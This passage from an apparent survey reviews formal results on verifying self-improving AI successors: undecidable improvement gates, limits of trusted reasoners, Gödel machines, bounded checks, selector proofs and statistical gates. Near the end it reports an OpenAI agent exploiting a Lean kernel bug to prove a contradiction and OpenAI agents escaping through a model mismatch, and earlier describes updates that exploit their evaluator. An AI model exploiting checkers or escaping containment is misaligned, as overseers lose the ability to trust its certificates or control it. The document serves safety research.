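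For the proof, let p be a program that outputs 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs V on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if V approves q and 1 if V rejects it. Since q is an improvement on p exactly when it outputs 1, V is wrong in both cases.

But the theorem also follows directly from the halting problem. For each machine e, let q_e be the program that simulates e and outputs 1 if the simulation ends. Then q_e improves on p exactly when e halts, so a correct gate would solve the halting problem. None of these candidates uses its own code or reacts to the gate. Moser and colleagues say that, for a gate of this kind, Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem.

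The self-referential proof adds a method for constructing, for any given gate, a particular update that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. Moser and colleagues see this as a formal counterpart of updates that exploit their evaluator. Anyone who can run the gate could in principle use the method. Keeping the gate's code secret would make this harder, but it would not make the gate correct, because some of the programs q_e would still fool it. The method is less alarming for a gate that never approves a bad update. Such a gate always rejects q, so the only harm is that it misses an improvement.

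Theorem 1 also differs from incompleteness in that every improvement has a proof. Whenever q improves on p, a finite run shows it, and even Robinson arithmetic can verify that run. A program that ran q and approved it on seeing the output 1 would approve exactly the improvements, but it would never reject a candidate that runs for ever. The theorem therefore depends on requiring the gate always to answer. For Safe(P), by contrast, no program that approves only safe successors approves all of them, even if it can search for ever. Moser and colleagues extend Theorem 1 to every score that depends only on the function a program computes and takes at least two comparable values. This includes scores for never returning a forbidden output, for which proofs can also be missing.

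Moser and colleagues' Theorem 2 is about a *searcher*, which receives p and the code of a *proposer*, a program that generates candidate updates. The searcher must always stop, and it must return a candidate that improves on p if the proposer generates one and report failure otherwise. They prove that no such searcher exists by constructing a proposer whose first candidate outputs 0 if the searcher returns it and 1 if not. The proposer's other candidates are all copies of p.

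The paper describes this result as further from Rice's theorem, because the searcher has to find only one improvement and may read the proposer's code. However, the proposer could offer the same candidate q_e every time. If e halts, the searcher has to return q_e, because it is an improvement and the only candidate. If e never halts, the searcher has to report failure. The searcher would therefore again solve the halting problem, and the proposer does not need to know anything about the searcher.

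Random choices do not help the gate either. Moser and colleagues consider a gate that tosses coins, always stops, and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most one third. Because it stops on every sequence of tosses, it has only finitely many possible runs for each pair of programs. An ordinary program can simulate all of these runs and return the more likely verdict, which gives the exact gate that Theorem 1 rules out.

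### What people can prove about a system they trust

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system that is both accurate and trusted can be a human-level reasoning system. A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct, though it may abstain. It is *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate, on whatever grounds. It is a *human-level reasoning system* if it can solve, with nonzero probability, every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. Accuracy here concerns only the system's answers, so it differs from Safe(P).

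In the simplest case, the system A is deterministic and always halts. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G halts, G runs forever; otherwise, G halts.

1. If A answered that G halts, G would run for ever and the answer would be wrong. So an accurate A does not give this answer.
2. G therefore stops.
3. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this reasoning. They have a proof that G halts, while A cannot give that answer.

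This version uses a program with access to its own code. The general proof, which also covers systems that are random or may never stop, uses a diagonal argument instead. G now takes a program P and a record r, and checks that r is a correct record of a run of A on P. If it is, and A's answer was that P halts on every input, G runs P on the input (P, r) and returns the result with "Not" in front. Otherwise G returns 0. If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when P halts on every input. But an accurate A cannot answer that G always halts. If it did, with record r, then G on the input (G, r) would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which no program that halts can do. Panigrahy and Sharan state this last step for every A, but it holds only if A is accurate, because an inaccurate A could answer that G always halts, and G would then run for ever on (G, r).

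Part of the theorem needs no self-application. An accurate system must abstain on some programs that halt on every input, because no program can list exactly the programs that do. But to show that people can do better, Panigrahy and Sharan need a particular program and a proof that it halts. Chaitin's argument would not provide such a proof. People who trust A could choose a number w by tossing coins and be 99.9 per cent sure that K(w) > L, which A can never claim for a suitable L, but they would still have no proof. The comparison between people and A therefore depends on a program whose reaction to A's answers makes it easy to analyse.

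A second AI system that assumes A is accurate can give the same proof, so the advantage is not specific to humans. One could also write a similar program about a particular person's answers. A itself could prove that G halts *if* A is accurate, but it cannot assert the conclusion without that condition. The second system relates to A as T + Con(T) relates to T. Panigrahy and Sharan also reject the reading that only humans have this advantage, and they distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine can.

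In the simplest case, people do not need to trust A. They can run G and watch it stop. That run is a finite proof that G halts, and Robinson arithmetic can verify it, so A's failure is not a case of incompleteness. A cannot use this proof because the run of G contains a complete run of A on the same question, which A would have to finish before answering.

Panigrahy and Sharan turn this into a limit on time. Given a limit of N steps, let G run A on the question of whether G, on its own code, runs for more than N steps. G stops at once if A answers yes, and otherwise runs forever. If A is accurate, G does not stop within N steps, and people who trust A can prove this in a few lines, however large N is. But if A answered yes in fewer than about N steps, G would stop within the limit and A would be wrong. A therefore has to abstain unless it runs for almost N steps. The diagonal argument proves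 more here than the reduction from halting, which implies nothing about such questions because running the program for N steps always answers them.

The same method applies to programs that may enter harmful states. A program can run A on its own code, enter a harmful state if A calls it harmless, and stop otherwise. If A always stops and is accurate, this program is harmless but A never certifies it. Panigrahy and Sharan assume that A does not enter harmful states while it runs, for the same reason that the simulation of machine e inside P_e had to be neutral. They also weaken accuracy to *calibration*, which requires the probability that A answers "halts" to be within 0.25 of the probability that the program halts. Even then, if A always stops, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but A always abstains on it.

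Retraining A to recognise G does not solve the problem, because someone can write a new G for the retrained system. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, more speculatively, that programs may come to call general-purpose AI systems in such ways. Designing a verifier to return no verdict on programs that call it would not cover every case, because a program might contain a rewritten copy of the verifier instead. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can recognise every program that computes the same answers as the verifier.

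## What can still be certified, and at what cost

A predecessor can certify many successors despite these limits, but every method of doing so gives something up.

| What the gate asks for | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| A proof of Safe(P) | Safe successors that have no known proof |
| A check of every case up to a limit | Any guarantee beyond the limit |
| A proof that T proves each single case | The universal claim as a theorem of T |
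| A low error rate | Certainty |

### Accepting only successors with a proof

A gate that requires a certificate for Safe(P) rejects infinitely many safe programs, but developers can design a safe program so that it can be certified. Kang and Kim recommend that anyone building a system to contain an AI agent prove the system safe before deployment, as developers of verified software do, instead of building first and looking for a proof later. They see the same approach in the 2024 proposal for *guaranteed safe AI* by David Dalrymple and colleagues, in which a verifier uses a mathematical model of the world to check an AI system against a specification.

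*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo et al., 2024) applies this approach to AI models. It starts with a finite set of models and operations, where the models provably have a desired property and the operations provably preserve it. Every system built from these also has the property, and a program can list all such systems.

Melo and colleagues' most practical construction is a filter. It needs a *judge*, a program that decides for any input and output whether the output is acceptable, and a default output that the judge accepts. The filter returns the model's output if the judge accepts it, and the default otherwise. As long as the model always halts, the filtered system provably never returns an unacceptable output, and this can be proved without analysing the model. The filter adds running time and makes answers less accurate, since the default replaces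 everything the judge rejects. Melo and colleagues consider writing the judge the main difficulty.

Kang and Kim point out that such barriers block only what passes through them. A proof that the filtered system is safe must therefore also show that the model has no other way to affect the world.

Melo and colleagues warn that a language model run in a loop as an agent may never halt, and that a judge of single outputs does not cover the whole loop. They propose forcing the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. Guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable only if the inputs are limited as well, though they argue that halting is enough. For example, a program could take an input x, simulate machine e for x steps, and return a forbidden output if e has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe exactly when e never halts. If inputs have at most L bits,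 one can in principle check all of them, but their number grows as 2^L.

The Gödel machine rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives it axioms about its hardware, initial code and utility function. He calls its rewrites globally optimal because each proof must also show that it would not be better to keep searching for another rewrite. But Moser and colleagues show that every proof requirement of this kind excludes infinitely many improvements.

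They again score a program 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. If the current program p has already stopped with output 0, running the candidate q once can prove that q is better. If p runs forever, the proof must also show that p never outputs 1, which is a Π1 claim and may have no proof. For example, suppose p simulates machine e and outputs 1 if e halts, while q outputs 1 immediately. Then q is better than p exactly when e never halts.

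For this score, the gate could avoid the loss by requiring only a proof that q is no worse than p. One run proves that q has the highest possible score, so the gate could accept every improvement, although it would also accept changes that make no difference.

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber replies that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans will not find a useful one either. That is plausible for humans who reason from the machine's axioms, but someone who also believes those axioms are consistent can prove more theorems and use them to justify a rewrite. The machine cannot simply adopt this belief, because Schmidhuber's rule lets it replace axioms only with "theorems derivable from the original axioms" (quoted in Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, 2026).

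Developers of current self-improving systems have largely given up on such proofs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that these developers use statistical estimates and benchmarks instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, can rewrite the code that organises its work, but it relies on external benchmarks and human-designed criteria.

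### Checking every case up to a limit

A gate can avoid general proofs by limiting its claim to finitely many cases. In Moser and colleagues' Theorem 3, the gate runs each program for at most N steps and limits both the number of candidates and the time for generating each one. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 within N steps. The gate simulates the current program and every candidate within these limits, then returns the first candidate with a higher score than the current program. It always stops, returns only candidates that raise this limited score, and finds one if any exists within the limits. The gate may use constant limits or calculate them from the programs it receives.

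This gate also works against a candidate that runs the gate and then does the opposite of its prediction. Running the gate takes more than N steps, because it includes simulating candidates for N steps, so this candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

The same method can establish that a successor commits no violation within N steps on any input up to a certain length, but not what it does at step N + 1. This is enough if something reliably stops the successor after N steps, but then developers cannot run the successor for longer.

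The true score can also get worse while the limited score improves. In Moser and colleagues' Proposition 2, a benchmark counts the tasks that a program completes within the time limit, while the true score also counts tasks completed later. Each update makes one slow success fast and turns another slow success into a failure. With six tasks, the versions score as follows:

| Version | Fast successes | Slow successes | Failures | Benchmark score | True score |
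|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update, because each one raises the benchmark score. With 2k tasks, the benchmark score rises from 0 to k in k updates, while the true score falls from 2k to k. None of the programs reacts to the gate or tries to deceive it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a larger time limit, which would reveal the lost successes. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposed updates adapt to the test schedule. Certificates avoid this problem if every version is certified against the same specification, because the last version then provably meets the same specification as the first.

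A theory can also prove its own consistency up to a limit on proof length. Let Conₙ(T) be the statement that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. For theories such as PA, Pudlák showed that the shortest proof of Conₙ(T) in T has length at most polynomial in n, and Friedman and Pudlák showed that it needs at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε > 0. If we add the unbounded statement Con(T) as an axiom, about log n symbols are enough, because we only have to write down the number n.

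Conₙ(T) gives a predecessor a guarantee that lasts for a limited time. Suppose that the successor runs a program b after finding a certificate for it of at most m symbols, and that b later commits a violation. The certificate and a calculation that reproduces the violating run together prove a contradiction in T. Conₙ(T) rules out any such proof that fits into n symbols, so b commits no violation early enough for the calculation to fit into the remaining n − m symbols or so. The guarantee covers every program with a certificate of at most m symbols, but a longer guarantee requires a longer proof of Conₙ(T).

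### Proving each case separately

If a program P is safe, T can calculate any single run of P and so prove that the run is harmless. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) uses proofs of single cases to argue that PA can verify its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem but denies that Con(PA) is the right way to express consistency.

Let C(n) be the statement that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA. Con(PA) is the single sentence "for every x, C(x)". Artemov instead considers the infinite series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. A *selector proof* of such a series has two parts:

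- a simple program s, the *selector*, that computes for each n a proof of C(n) in PA;
- one ordinary proof in PA that, for every x, s(x) is a proof of C(x).

The selector works as follows.

1. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof in PA. If not, a calculation establishes C(n).
2. If n does code a proof, the selector finds a number k that limits how complex the formulas in the proof are. PA has a formula Tr_k that defines truth for all sentences up to this complexity, although no formula defines truth for all sentences.
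3. PA proves that the axioms in the coded proof satisfy Tr_k and that the rules of inference preserve it. By induction, every line of the coded proof satisfies Tr_k.
4. PA also proves that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Tr_k. So the coded proof does not end in 0 = 1, and the selector has a proof of C(n).

Truth up to complexity k thus serves as an invariant for the coded proof, like evenness for the toy controller.

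A selector proof, however, establishes only that PA proves C(x) for every x. Concluding that C(x) holds for every x requires uniform reflection, which PA cannot prove for itself. A trivial selector is enough to show that PA proves every C(x), even without the truth formulas. Given x, it checks whether x codes a proof of a contradiction. If it does not, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this. If it does, the selector derives C(x) from the contradiction, since everything follows from a contradiction. PA can verify that this selector always works without any evidence that the second case never occurs.

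Artemov replies that this selector does not correspond to a genuine proof of consistency. He requires an informal mathematical argument for consistency, and uses the selector proof to check that the argument needs nothing beyond PA. He adds that logicians already rely on such informal judgements. For example, PA can prove an artificial consistency formula based on Rosser's work, but logicians dismiss it because it does not properly express consistency. Artemov also considers Con(PA) too strong, because in nonstandard models it covers extra "numbers" that do not code any real proof.

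This is a reasonable answer to the trivial selector, but the informal argument then has to supply all the evidence for consistency. Artemov's own selector also works for PA with any additional axiom A, even one that contradicts PA. The enlarged theory proves A, so it also proves that A satisfies Tr_k, and the remaining steps are unchanged. The formal part therefore works whether or not the theory is consistent. To accept the informal argument, one must already believe that the axioms are true.

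Artemov says his result removes a perceived barrier to self-verifying AI, and this is partly true for safety claims. Suppose a gate accepts P if T has a selector proof that each run of P is harmless.

1. The gate has a proof in T that, for every x, s(x) is a proof that run x is harmless. This is a Π1 theorem, because a program can check each case.
2. If T is consistent, its Π1 theorems are true. So T really does prove that each run is harmless.
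3. Whether a given finite run is harmless is a matter of calculation, and a consistent T proves nothing false about it. So P is safe.

The gate is thus reliable if T is consistent, which is the same assumption that a gate accepting only certificates needs. But it also accepts some programs that T cannot prove safe, such as the successor that runs every program for which it finds a certificate in T. If a run of this successor contained a violation, a selector could derive a contradiction from the certificate and the violating run, and then derive whatever it needed from the contradiction. Designers who trust that T is consistent could therefore let a predecessor approve this successor despite the Löbian obstacle. However, the predecessor would not have a proof that its successor is safe, and it would also approve the successor if T were inconsistent.

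The method does not extend to successors with much stronger theories. Artemov reports that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently observed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), or of any theory that contains it. PA can prove the universal claim as well as each single case when all the proofs that the selector produces use the same finite set of PA's axioms, because PA can prove that whatever follows from such a set is true.

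### Weak theories that prove their own consistency

Gödel's second theorem does not apply to every theory. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard, 2001) studies consistent theories that can prove their own consistency. We can make a theory assert its own consistency by adding an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the theory together with this axiom. For PA and many weaker theories, adding this axiom makes the theory inconsistent.

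Willard avoids this by using subtraction and division in place of addition and multiplication. His theories do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Some of them can then prove that no contradiction has a *cut-free* proof, a restricted kind that does not use general lemmas. To prove that no ordinary proof reaches a contradiction, they must also lack the assumption that every pair of numbers has a sum. One of them does not even prove that every number is followed by another.

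These theories can be strong in other respects. One of them proves every Π1 theorem of PA, rewritten in terms of subtraction and division, so it proves a version of every safety claim that PA proves. But it is too weak to show that the rewritten claim means the same as the original.

Willard also shows that these results cannot be improved much. Pudlák had proved that no consistent extension of Robinson arithmetic can prove its own consistency with respect to ordinary proofs. A version of Löb's theorem applies even to much weaker theories, and it prevents a theory like Willard's from proving that all its own Π1 theorems are true. His theories can, however, prove a limited reflection principle. In one version, if a claim is provable, it holds for all numbers up to x, provided that some number is larger than x + 1. A predecessor could use this to trust its successor's safety claims for runs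 of limited size, but not for all runs, because its theory does not prove that there is always a larger number.

### Accepting a small error rate

A gate that gives up certainty can accept successors on statistical evidence. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can allow endless improvement at limited risk. At step n, the system proposes a change to its own parameters. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the change if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires

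$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

The condition on δₙ limits the expected number of unsafe changes that the gate accepts. The condition on TPRₙ ensures that the gate does not eventually stop accepting safe changes.

Scrivens proves that a classifier cannot meet both conditions if δₙ falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ, for some p greater than 1, and if safe and unsafe changes overlap enough in the features that the classifier sees. Overlap means that any group of feature values that occurs among safe changes also occurs among unsafe ones. A classifier that lowers δₙ must then reject more safe changes as well. In quantitative terms,

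$$\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}$$

for constants C and β, with β less than 1, that depend on the overlap. For example, if δₙ = 1/n² and β = ⅔, then TPRₙ is at most C/n^(4/3), and the sum of these terms is finite. Scrivens notes that the theorem does not cover some risks that fall more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), for which a classifier may be able to meet both conditions.

Scrivens calculates an upper bound on a classifier's performance over a finite number of steps. Suppose that the feature values of safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions one standard deviation apart, and that the δₙ add up to 1. The TPRₙ then add up to at most about 87 over a million steps. If every proposal were safe, the classifier would accept at most about 87 of the million, whereas one that accepts half of all safe changes would accept 500,000. If every proposal were unsafe and the errors were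 independent, the classifier would still have a chance of about 63 per cent of accepting at least one unsafe change.

Scrivens's alternative is a gate that checks the size of each change. It starts from parameters θ₀ that are known to be safe by some margin m. If a constant L limits how much the system's behaviour can change per unit of distance in the parameters, every setting within distance m/L of θ₀ is also safe. The gate accepts exactly these settings, so δₙ is 0.

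The gate that measures distance also sorts changes into two classes, and a classifier given the distance as a feature could apply the same rule, although Scrivens presents the result as a fundamental difference between classification and verification. The theorem does not apply to such a classifier because no unsafe changes occur within that distance, so the required overlap is missing. The result therefore shows the value of a feature for which someone has proved a safe range. The sum of the TPRₙ also counts accepted changes without measuring progress, and a system that stays close to θ₀ may soon run out of improvements.

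Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by changing 147,456 additional parameters. A setting counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after training. Scrivens estimated L from random changes and multiplied the estimate by five. All 50 random settings within a distance of 2.53 were safe, and 8 of 100 settings further away were unsafe. The gate accepted about 35 per cent of safe changes.

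The experiment is weak evidence for the method. The margin m was 16.31 and L was estimated at 0.168, which gives a radius m/L of about 97, but a separate rule capped the radius at 2.53, half the size of the original parameters. The test therefore did not cover most of the region that would be safe if the estimate of L were correct. If any of the eight unsafe settings lay in that region, the estimate is wrong. Within the smaller radius, random changes raised perplexity by at most about 0.05, but a system optimising its own parameters might find more harmful changes. Scrivens acknowledges that the guarantee depends on L being correct. For up to 17,408 parameters, he reports limits that he derived analytically instead of estimating.

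### What a safety proof rests on

Even a certificate for Safe(P) does not by itself make the deployed system safe. Kang and Kim list four further conditions, none of which the certificate establishes:

- the checker accepts only real proofs in T;
- T is consistent;
- the specification describes what people mean by safety;
- the deployed system can do nothing that the model of it in the proof cannot do.

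The condition on the checker is itself a safety claim, because it is a Π1 claim about a program. Kang and Kim illustrate the risk with Lean, the widely used proof checker in which Moser and colleagues verified their three theorems. Its core program, the *kernel*, makes the final check on every proof. Citing Lean's release notes, Kang and Kim report that version 4.32.1 fixed a kernel bug that made it possible to prove false statements, and that an OpenAI model helped find it. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more such bugs, which OpenAI had found by using AI to attack the checker. An OpenAI agent had exploited one of them in two different ways to prove a contradiction.

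A bug of this kind defeats the whole gate, because a proof of a contradiction can be turned into a certificate for any program. It is especially dangerous when a capable AI system searches for the certificates, since exploiting the checker may be easier than finding a real proof. Developers can reduce the risk by using a second, independent checker, proving the kernel correct in another theory, or keeping the kernel small enough for people to check.

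No proof can show that the formal definitions in a specification match what people intended. Mathematicians have the same problem. In October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, and Kang and Kim note that the catalogue of these formal proofs listed its own review status as unchecked. Lean can confirm that a formal statement has a proof, but people have to read the definitions to know whether it is the statement they wanted.

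A safety proof applies to a deployed system only if the model used in the proof matches that system, a condition that proofs in pure mathematics don't have. A mismatch let OpenAI's agents escape in July 2026. Developers can reuse a checker, a theory and often a specification for many successors, but they have to compare the model with the real system again for every deployment, and any attacker will look for differences between the two.
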